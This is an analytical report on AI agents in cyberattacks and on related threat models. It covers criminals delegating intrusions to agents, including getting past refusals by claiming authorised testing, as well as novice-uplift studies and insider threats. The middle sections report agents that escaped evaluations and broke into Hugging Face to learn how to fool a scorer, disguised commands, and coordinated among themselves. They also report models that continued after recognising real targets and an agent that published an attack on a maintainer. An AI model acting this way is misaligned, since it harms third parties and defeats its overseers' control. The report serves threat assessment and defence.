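Four well-documented campaigns show how people and agents have divided the work of breaking into computers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the data's owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. AWS reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026.

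OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by a security research group, is based on more than 1,000 agent sessions that an attacker had left on somebody else's server. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report from October, describes the most recent campaign, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies at a cost of about $50 each.

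| Campaign | What the person supplied | What the AI did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (Anthropic) | A standing file with a cover story, preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets | Found openings, broke in, chose what to steal, set the ransoms and wrote the notes | Demands ran from $75,000 to over $500,000, with no payments on record |
| Firewalls (AWS) | Well-known hacking tools and requests for plans | Wrote plans, commands and a large set of custom tools | Patched systems, closed ports and anything that called for improvisation |
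| Captured logs (OALABS) | Vague instructions and a claim to be an authorised tester | Researched targets, wrote attack code, took data and estimated its value | No sign that the attacker made any money |
| Company websites (Claims Journal) | Preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters | Probed sites unaided, typically for about 23 hours per success | Roughly nine in ten sites had not fallen by mid-October |

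The extortion case is weak evidence about novices. Anthropic called the operation sophisticated, and the instruction file described attack methods in detail, so whoever wrote it knew a good deal about intrusions. But the instructions were only preferences, and Claude decided how to get into each network and which data to take. When the first attempts to hide malware from antivirus programs failed, Claude came up with others.

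The attacker in the OALABS logs comes closest to a pure case. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he preferred directives such as "recon this" and let Claude fill in the rest. The agent looked up which services a company had exposed, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. The attacker lacked the caution that usually comes with such technical ability, and asked the same agent to edit a résumé that contained his full name, education and LinkedIn profile.

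The skill of the operator behind the October campaign is unknown. Snorre Fagerland, who publishes as Snorre at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) linked it to 14 control panels holding more than 1,100 attack projects. The projects ran on Cairn, an open-source system in which agents work from a starting point toward a goal. They post each fact they discover to a shared board, decide what to try next and repeat until they reach the goal. A person can add hints but doesn't have to.

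The tasks seem to have come from an automated feed, which had already checked that each site was a real shop with enough traffic to be worth attacking. Someone had to build that feed, perhaps with an agent's help, which is a reason not to assume low skill. But the operator also left the control panels open to anyone on the internet. Reuters describes one hacker, while Snorre also refers to a group. The case is good evidence that an operator now has to type very little, but weak evidence of how much knowledge the work requires.

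All three of the 2026 campaigns were discovered because their operators were careless. The firewall attacker kept plans and victims' data on a public server, and the other two left their logs or control panels where researchers could read them. A more careful operator would have left much less evidence, so these cases can't be used to estimate how many people work this way or how often they succeed.

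### How much the operator's skill still matters

Cisco and Anthropic drew nearly opposite conclusions from what they saw in 2026. Cisco Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Unskilled people could put together malicious projects that technically worked but had trouble extending or improving them, while skilled people built far more than the researchers had thought possible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

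The evidence for both conclusions is selective. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and acknowledges that they are not typical misuse. Cisco Talos could study only people who had left logs.

The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement too. One person in the Cisco Talos logs used AI to build a bulk email platform, often with instructions as short as "u do it". The person understood email delivery well but had only novice-to-intermediate skill in software. The platform failed to sign its messages correctly throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail eventually began to limit them. The AI system spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its earlier changes had caused.

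A mail platform has to work every day, so a fault that nobody can find ruins it, but someone with a list of 1,200 websites to attack can fail at 1,100 of them and still have a hundred victims. If this explanation is right, the operator's skill matters least in bulk crime and most when the attacker can't risk failing, for example when only one target will do or when the first attempt will alert the defenders. That would also fit Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, in which technical sophistication was a poor predictor of the rest of the risk score.

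### Did they only beat weak targets?

A sceptic can argue that these attackers got into places almost anyone could have entered, which fairly describes the firewall campaign. AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The attacker found login pages that companies had left open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked where there was no second check on identity. Inside the networks, the attacker took over the central account systems of several organisations, but largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward, automated routes. The attacker moved on from targets with better defences.

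By October the description fitted less well. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that some of the agents' techniques had impressed him. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said, using the trade's name for amateurs who run other people's tools. In an example from Claims Journal, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched for related systems. They found a control panel, spotted a subtle flaw in how it processed data, and after hours of trial and error reported that they could run commands on the server.

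Anthropic describes a comparable case in which a French-speaking activist, working alone against European political organisations, used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The attack worked on at least four sites. At least 14 of the activist's 42 intended targets suffered a breach of their internal systems. The activist was evidently capable of directing a large software project, so the case is better evidence of what one person can do than of what a beginner can do.

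The sceptic still has a point about the methods used and the data taken. None of the operations Anthropic described depended on an entirely new technique, and most relied on familiar means of entry such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took in the October campaign. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins said a supplier ran the website involved.

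The four campaigns also include no case in which a low-skill operator chose one well-defended target in advance and broke into it. That absence matters for a threat model about banks or power grids, but it is much less reassuring about a regional hospital with out-of-date software, which is a weak target and can still suffer a severe attack.

The cost of each attempt also matters. In the October campaign, about $5,000 of computing bought some 1,200 attempts, or roughly $4 each, and one in twelve succeeded. The general relationship is:

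Cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose attacks on harder targets succeeded only once in a thousand attempts. At $4 an attempt, a success would cost about $4,000, far less than the lowest ransom the 2025 extortionist demanded. The real figure would be higher, because agents would spend longer on a difficult target. An attacker who wants to breach one particular bank also has to keep attacking that bank, and each failure may put its staff on guard. Even so, a high failure rate is a much weaker defense against an attacker who pays $4 an attempt than against one who pays a team of professionals.

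The models used in these campaigns also lag behind the best available. OALABS noted that the attacker it studied had used models at least a generation old, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards. The 2026 campaigns therefore probably understate what low-skill operators could do with the strongest agents.

### Work that needs hands

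An agent can run commands on a computer, but in most laboratories a person still has to do the physical work. A chatbot there mainly gives a beginner knowledge, which the beginner has to turn into careful movements and correct judgements about what is in the dish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much advice from language models helps novices with laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, about four-fifths of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

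The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. They also switched off the models' safety classifiers, which might otherwise have blocked some answers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, too few for the one-person difference to be meaningful. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That gap was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with AI also tended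 to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got through.

The trial was too small to settle the question for the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they found, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial still gives good reason to doubt that chatbots of that period turned many beginners into competent virologists, which one might have expected from some benchmark scores.

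Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how a procedure should look. Those who used AI were less confident in its help at the end than in the second week, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones.

Novices did far better when the biology took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had access to models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and on three of the four sets with an expert baseline they beat experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the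 novices sometimes made the results worse, although the laboratory work could not proceed without them.

Some of the obstacles people faced in the laboratory were also digital. One task required them to analyse DNA sequences and choose matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised biology systems make fewer such errors. An agent that did this part reliably would probably raise the success rate on that task, although the manual obstacles would remain. The trial also left out two hard parts of a real project, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show how many beginners would complete a whole project. The researchers warn that it also doesn't estimate what would happen if models could operate automated laboratory equipment.

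Where a computer already controls equipment, execution uplift can have physical effects without anyone doing manual work. According to Anthropic, criminals who had broken into an energy company boasted that they could remotely set the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Laboratory robots could make something similar possible in biology. To judge whether execution uplift applies to a physical attack, an assessor should therefore consider both the model and how much of the necessary equipment can be controlled by software.

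### Abilities that matter more

How well a model explains things matters much less to an attacker who delegates the work to it than to one who does the work themselves. Tests of biological or technical knowledge are still relevant because an agent needs that knowledge too, but a high score doesn't show that the agent can use it for hours without help.

The October intrusions typically took about 23 hours, so an agent's ability to persist with a long task matters. Its ability to recover from errors may matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right the first time in 95% of cases. If nobody can repair a failed step, the attack succeeds 36% of the time. If the agent can repair half of its own failures, the attack succeeds 60% of the time, and if it can repair four out of five, 82%. A skilled operator could have made those repairs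 by hand, so an agent that fixes more of its own failures narrows the gap between experts and beginners.

An agent told only to "recon this" has to work out what information would be useful, which lead to follow and when it has finished. An expert would have specified much of that in advance. Benchmarks usually specify it too, because clearly defined tasks are easier to grade, so they supply some of the skill that a low-skill operator lacks.

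The agent also has to report accurately on its own work. The owner of the bulk email platform had enough experience with email to notice that something was wrong when a report showed 2,050 messages sent and exactly 2,050 delivered. Someone without that experience would have believed the report and carried on with a broken system. An agent that overstates its success is therefore a bigger handicap for a beginner than for an expert, and making agents more honest would have the drawback of making them more useful to beginners.

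Short instructions also make misuse harder to recognise. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the attacker in the OALABS logs met only ten policy blocks, nine from Claude and one from OpenAI's Codex, and usually got past them by rewording the request as part of an authorised security test. Help Net Security reported that most of the blocks came late, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. By then the agent had already done the technical work. A two-word request gives a safeguard little to judge, so the safeguard also needs to consider what the agent does next. Developers can often see this, since the attackers in Cisco's logs relied mostly on closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

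### A test in which the novice gives only a goal

OpenAI's biological tests for GPT-5.6 scored the model alone, and Hong and colleagues measured people who had to do the work by hand. Neither measured how far a person gets by setting a goal and leaving the rest to an agent. For cyberattacks, evaluators could test this on their own purpose-built networks.

Participants would have no security training. The evaluators would give each of them an agent, a spending limit and a goal in ordinary language, such as obtaining a particular file from a fictional company. Participants would then instruct the agent in their own words. The evaluators would record whether the agent achieved the goal, how much the attempt cost and how many times the participant had to step in.

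The interventions need sorting by the skill they require, because a count alone would be misleading. Typing "continue" takes no skill and copying an error message back takes very little, but telling the agent that it has misunderstood the layout of the network takes a lot. If novices succeed after fifty interventions like typing "continue", the agent has done the work.

The results would be hard to interpret without comparison groups. A group of experts using the same agent would show how much skill still adds. If novices reached the aim in 30% of attempts and experts in 35%, separate tiers would make little sense for that kind of attack, but they would still be informative if novices managed only 5%. Runs in which the evaluators give the agent a fixed goal, with no participant, would show whether novices help or hinder it. Zhang's results suggest they may hinder it, though the owner of the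 email platform helped by catching implausible figures. A group with ordinary internet access and no AI would provide the baseline for measuring uplift.

The laboratory trial's planners overestimated how many beginners would finish, and were left with only nine successes to compare. A test of goal-only operators should therefore record partial progress and include targets of graded difficulty, from a company with default passwords to one with up-to-date software and staff watching for intruders. Graded targets would also quantify the argument about weak targets by measuring the level of defense at which novices with agents stop succeeding. Evaluators would have to repeat the test as models change, which is expensive, though later rounds could reuse the same networks.

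The test is worth running both with and without the model's safeguards. Running it without them measures what the agent could do for a beginner who had bypassed them or found an unrestricted model. The version with safeguards measures what a beginner can get from the product as sold, including whether a simple claim of authorisation is enough to get past them. The difference between the two results is the protection that the safeguards provide against beginners.

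Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as success. The attacker in the OALABS logs got into at least 14 companies, but the researchers found no sign that he made money from it. If the threat model concerns extortion, a test that stops when the agent gets in will overstate the danger from people like him. The test should continue until the operator has something to sell or a credible threat to make, because the agent may not give a beginner enough help to get that far.

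## AI agents acting with little human direction

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. While trying to pass the test, agents running on the models left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An actor profile is hard to fill in for a case like this because no person intended to attack Hugging Face, whereas someone who types "recon this" into an agent has still decided to attack a target.

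People use "autonomous" both for such agents and for agents that criminals set running and leave alone. These cases need different safeguards, so it helps to sort them by how much a person decided.

### Four degrees of direction

| Degree | What a person decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | The harmful goal, and whether each step goes ahead | What to propose next |
| Delegated | The harmful goal | Every step towards it |
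| Overreaching | A harmless goal | To do harm in pursuit of that goal |
| Self-directed | Nothing that explains the harm | The goal and the steps |

In a supervised or delegated attack, someone wants the harm, so a threat model can still describe that person. An agent that overreaches causes harm its user did not want. A self-directed agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

Most criminals who steer AI agents neither fully supervise them nor fully delegate to them. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke its attacks into small tasks, which Claude carried out without the full context. The hackers directed Claude closely, though assigning a task involves less supervision than approving each command.

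Whether a goal is harmful depends on the circumstances as well as the wording. The instruction "Break into this server" is harmless if the server is part of an exercise. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 all began with an instruction to attack something, so an assessor who looked only at the instruction would mistake them for delegated attacks.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and that some may have no solution. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

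The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

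OpenAI first said that the models wanted the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the flags within hours of making contact. However, the agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

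The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

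The attack caused less damage than it might have. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Its staff also found that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was only simulated, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible:

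| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 9–13 July | The attack takes place, by Hugging Face's dating |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
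| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

On this timeline, OpenAI identified the source eleven days after the attack began and four days after the victim, Hugging Face, announced it. By then, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

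Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and nothing in the later investigations contradicts him. OpenAI had asked the agents only to complete a test, and they overreached. Many of them recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to reach its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as authorisation, although no person had given any. A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical".

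OpenAI left the agents' prompt out of its August report, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell how clearly the instructions ruled out attacks on other companies.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic noticed them. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything.

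Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing partner whose threat-model chart lists the AI model as an actor. Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real, and in all four it continued.
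- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Claude also overreached, but mostly because it misunderstood what environment it was in, whereas OpenAI's agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model's aims. This interpretation suits Anthropic as the developer, and it fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the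 real company must be part of the exercise, which is at best a weak justification for continuing.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In a statement quoted by CTV News, it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access, which the model used to exploit a flaw in a third party's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a source who said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. In its first statements, Meta didn't disclose whether the model mistook the service for part of the exercise.

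### What a person did in the JadePuffer attack

In *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the security company Sysdig described what it believes is the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent entered an exposed server, attacked a separate production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it diagnosed the fault and issued a working fix 31 seconds later. Its code also contained comments explaining why it had chosen each target, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. This is good evidence that a model was choosing the steps.

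The incident is much weaker evidence about the person behind the model. Clark had no access to the agent's instructions, so he can't say who chose the victim. Sysdig never saw the agent steal the database's administrator password from the victim, so a person may have supplied it. The payment address in the ransom note matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's documentation. Either the model reproduced the address from memory, in which case nobody checked the note, or the operator controls that wallet.

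The agent also failed to save the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, sees this as the work of an unskilled human who directed the agent. He is concerned that many reports "lose sight of the operator" (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*).

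JadePuffer returned later in July with the same contact address and a purpose-built encryption program that handled its keys properly. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) considers the change consistent with an operator who invested in better tools between the two campaigns. Somebody who wanted money therefore probably let an agent work out how to get it, but how often that person checked on the agent is unknown.

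### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he cited a rule that contributions must come from people. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

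The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. In the owner's account, which Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The owner usually replied to the agent in five to ten words and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The file that set the agent's personality included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" but no instruction to attack anybody.

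Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them, which suggests that it acted autonomously. However, the owner is anonymous, and there are no logs of the owner's exchanges with the agent. The percentages are one careful victim's judgement, but the case probably belongs with the overreaching agents. The incident also required no advanced hacking ability.

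### Has an agent acted on a goal that nobody gave it?

None of these incidents is a clear case of a self-directed agent, though two come close. The file that set MJ Rathbun's personality included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the owner did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared there. If the agent added that line, its combativeness came partly from its own edit. Even so, the attack could have been a crude attempt to get its code accepted, which was part of the job its owner had given it.

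At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". METR found that some even ran experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results would help the others. One agent coordinated the group and sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. No person had asked for any of this. The group was still trying to pass OpenAI's test, so the agents were overreaching collectively, but an individual agent's goal might have come from another agent and only indirectly from a human.

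In its six runs, Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But investigators infer a model's aims largely from the reasoning it writes down, which can be wrong. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. A self-directed agent could have gone unnoticed, and assessors have no confirmed case from which to estimate how common such agents are.

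### Whether an agent is an actor

People who want agents listed as actors argue from the victim's position. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion, reconstruct thousands of events and report a crime before anyone knew where the attack had come from, and its staff would have had to do the same if a gang had sent the agents. Shambaugh similarly argues that the exact degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but changes little for everyone else, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way.

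A forecast based on a threat model that lists only people who want to do harm leaves out what happened at Hugging Face, even though the agents did much of what assessors expect of an organised group. They divided the labour, followed a coordinator and tried to alter the records of their own actions.

Critics object that misuse has to be deliberate, and nobody set out to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Developers use account checks, bans and refusals to stop criminals. Those measures would not have helped here, because the developer was running the models itself and had made no harmful request. Better training, isolation and monitoring would have helped.

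The more serious objection is that treating the agent as the actor draws attention away from the people responsible. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is accurate, but people decided to weaken the safeguards, leave the reasoning monitor off and let the evaluation continue after the June alert. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, which, unlike a model, can answer questions and pay damages. Walton makes the same objection about JadePuffer, where the person responsible is a criminal. Sysdig's term "agentic threat actor" means an operator whose attack capability comes from an AI agent, so it includes a person, whom many readers of the reports forgot.

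The victim's argument is a good reason to plan for such agents, but it is irrelevant to who should be held responsible for them. A threat model can serve both purposes if it lists the agent as the source of the harmful steps and separately records who ran it, who set its goal and who could have stopped it. In the JadePuffer case, all three would probably be the same criminal. In the Hugging Face case, all three would be OpenAI, and the incident would count as a developer losing control rather than as misuse. "Accident" isn't quite right either, because many agents noted that they were exceeding their task and continued.

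### Which abilities matter

As in delegated attacks, persistence matters far more than the ability to explain. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed among themselves came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. Developers want agents that persist, so they also need to test whether an agent will stop and report that a task is broken.

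Cooperation also matters, because it let agents achieve things that none could have achieved alone. The ability to recognise that a target is real matters too, although Opus 4.7 had that ability and continued anyway. Tests should therefore give separate scores for recognising a limit and for respecting it.

### Crossings per run, and what agents can reach

Anthropic reported incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six used the same scenario and hit the same company, so they are hardly independent. Anthropic did not report how many runs used each scenario. If only 600 runs had used the three faulty scenarios, the rate in those runs would have been 1%.

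OpenAI's figures allow only a rough estimate. If "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were between 0.7% and 3.5% of them. Even the lower figure is more than 160 times Anthropic's rate, but the gap doesn't measure how much more dangerous OpenAI's models are, because the tests differed and OpenAI's agents recruited one another. An agent that would have given up alone might join an attack already under way, so the rate probably depends on how many agents run at once and whether they can communicate. Reports would be more useful if they included both details.

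OpenAI has since found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The announcement does not include the starting rate. Over a million runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1,000 incidents if the starting rate were 10%, or 10 if it were 0.1%.

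Developers should also say what counts as crossing a limit, because contacting an outside system, getting into it and damaging it are different events that happen at different rates. They should separately count runs in which an agent reached a real system and then stopped, since this would show how often they were relying on the model to stop itself.

An evaluator can separately measure what agents would be able to reach during testing, before any agent starts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all wrong about what their agents could reach. An evaluator could check every connection from inside the test environment and list the outside systems, stored passwords, shared services and other agents within reach. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for one of its monitoring tools, according to Axios. A full list would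 be useful to attackers, so developers would have to show it to an auditor and publish only a summary.

The law may not require developers to report either figure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by two members of the US Congress, would make large developers report certain serious events, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

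## Insiders at AI developers, suppliers and cloud providers

OpenAI's agents could read the company's stored secrets because the agents were already running on its systems. Insiders also start with access, which an employer or business partner has given them. That access can be a password, the authority to approve a colleague's request, or an invitation to the meeting where researchers explain a new training method.

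An insider is someone who was given access. This includes the North Koreans who got remote programming jobs under false pretences, since their employers gave them accounts, but not an outsider who logs in with a stolen password. An employee who warns a regulator about a dangerous model may break a company rule, but there is no reason to classify that as misuse in a threat model. Executives are the hardest to classify, because a chief executive can often change the rule that would have forbidden an action. "Misuse" by an executive therefore has to mean breaking a standard the executive doesn't control, such as the law.

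### What an insider can do

The most familiar danger is that an insider steals a model's weights or what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. A thief with suitable computers can run stolen weights immediately. Stolen insights are useful only to someone with computing power, data and engineers, but they can improve every model built with them afterwards.

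An insider can also misuse a model without copying it. Developers keep versions with weaker safeguards for research and testing, as OpenAI did for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. An employee with access to such a version has fewer refusals to get around, and controls against theft don't prevent the misuse because the weights stay on the developer's systems.

Altering a model's behaviour is different because the harm reaches people who trust the model. The change can be as simple as a new line in its standing instructions or as elaborate as a hidden behaviour added during training. Finally, an insider may need no technical skill to help an outsider, for example by approving a false customer account or describing how the misuse detectors work.

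A control that works against one kind of insider act can be useless against another. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. Because the weights are so large, these limits make them hard to steal unnoticed. They would not stop an insider from memorising an idea that fits in two sentences, or from misusing the model where it already runs.

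### Junior staff, executives, coerced employees and suppliers

| Insider | Access that matters | Why ordinary checks may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher or engineer | Training data, code and sometimes weights | Harmful changes can look like normal work |
| Executive | Power to grant access or waive a review | The people who would object report to the executive |
| Employee coerced by a state | Whatever the job provides | The employee may have a clean record and no wish to do harm |
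| Staff of a supplier or cloud provider | Servers, training data or test environments | The developer neither hires nor supervises them |

*AI Integrity*, a 2026 paper by Banerjee and Aarne, compares executives with junior engineers. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Junior engineers lack that authority, but they work directly on training data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

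States can recruit people in either position. The methods Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list include bribery, extortion, seduction and "candidate placement", in which a state trains its own people to win sensitive jobs. They describe candidate placement as costly but highly effective. AI may make it easier, since the North Korean workers' reliance on Claude suggests that a state may no longer need to find spies who are also good programmers.

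Suppliers' staff are easy to overlook because no single company has a complete list of them. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including protection against their own insiders. A cloud provider that misuses a model as a matter of company policy is a separate problem. During Anthropic's hacking tests, a mistake involving an outside testing partner gave Claude internet access. A malicious employee of such a partner could have done the same on purpose.

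### Linwei Ding and the value of access

An outside group might need a hundred people and $10 million, the resources of RAND's OC4 level, to reach a well-protected set of files that an employee can open as part of their job. In the four-factor notation, such an employee's chance of access is close to 100%, and their chance of success may be high whatever their skill. The main reason to worry less about these employees is that there are few of them.

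Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the best-documented example of an insider at an AI developer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal account on Google's cloud service. The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

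A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge upheld the theft convictions, though his ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

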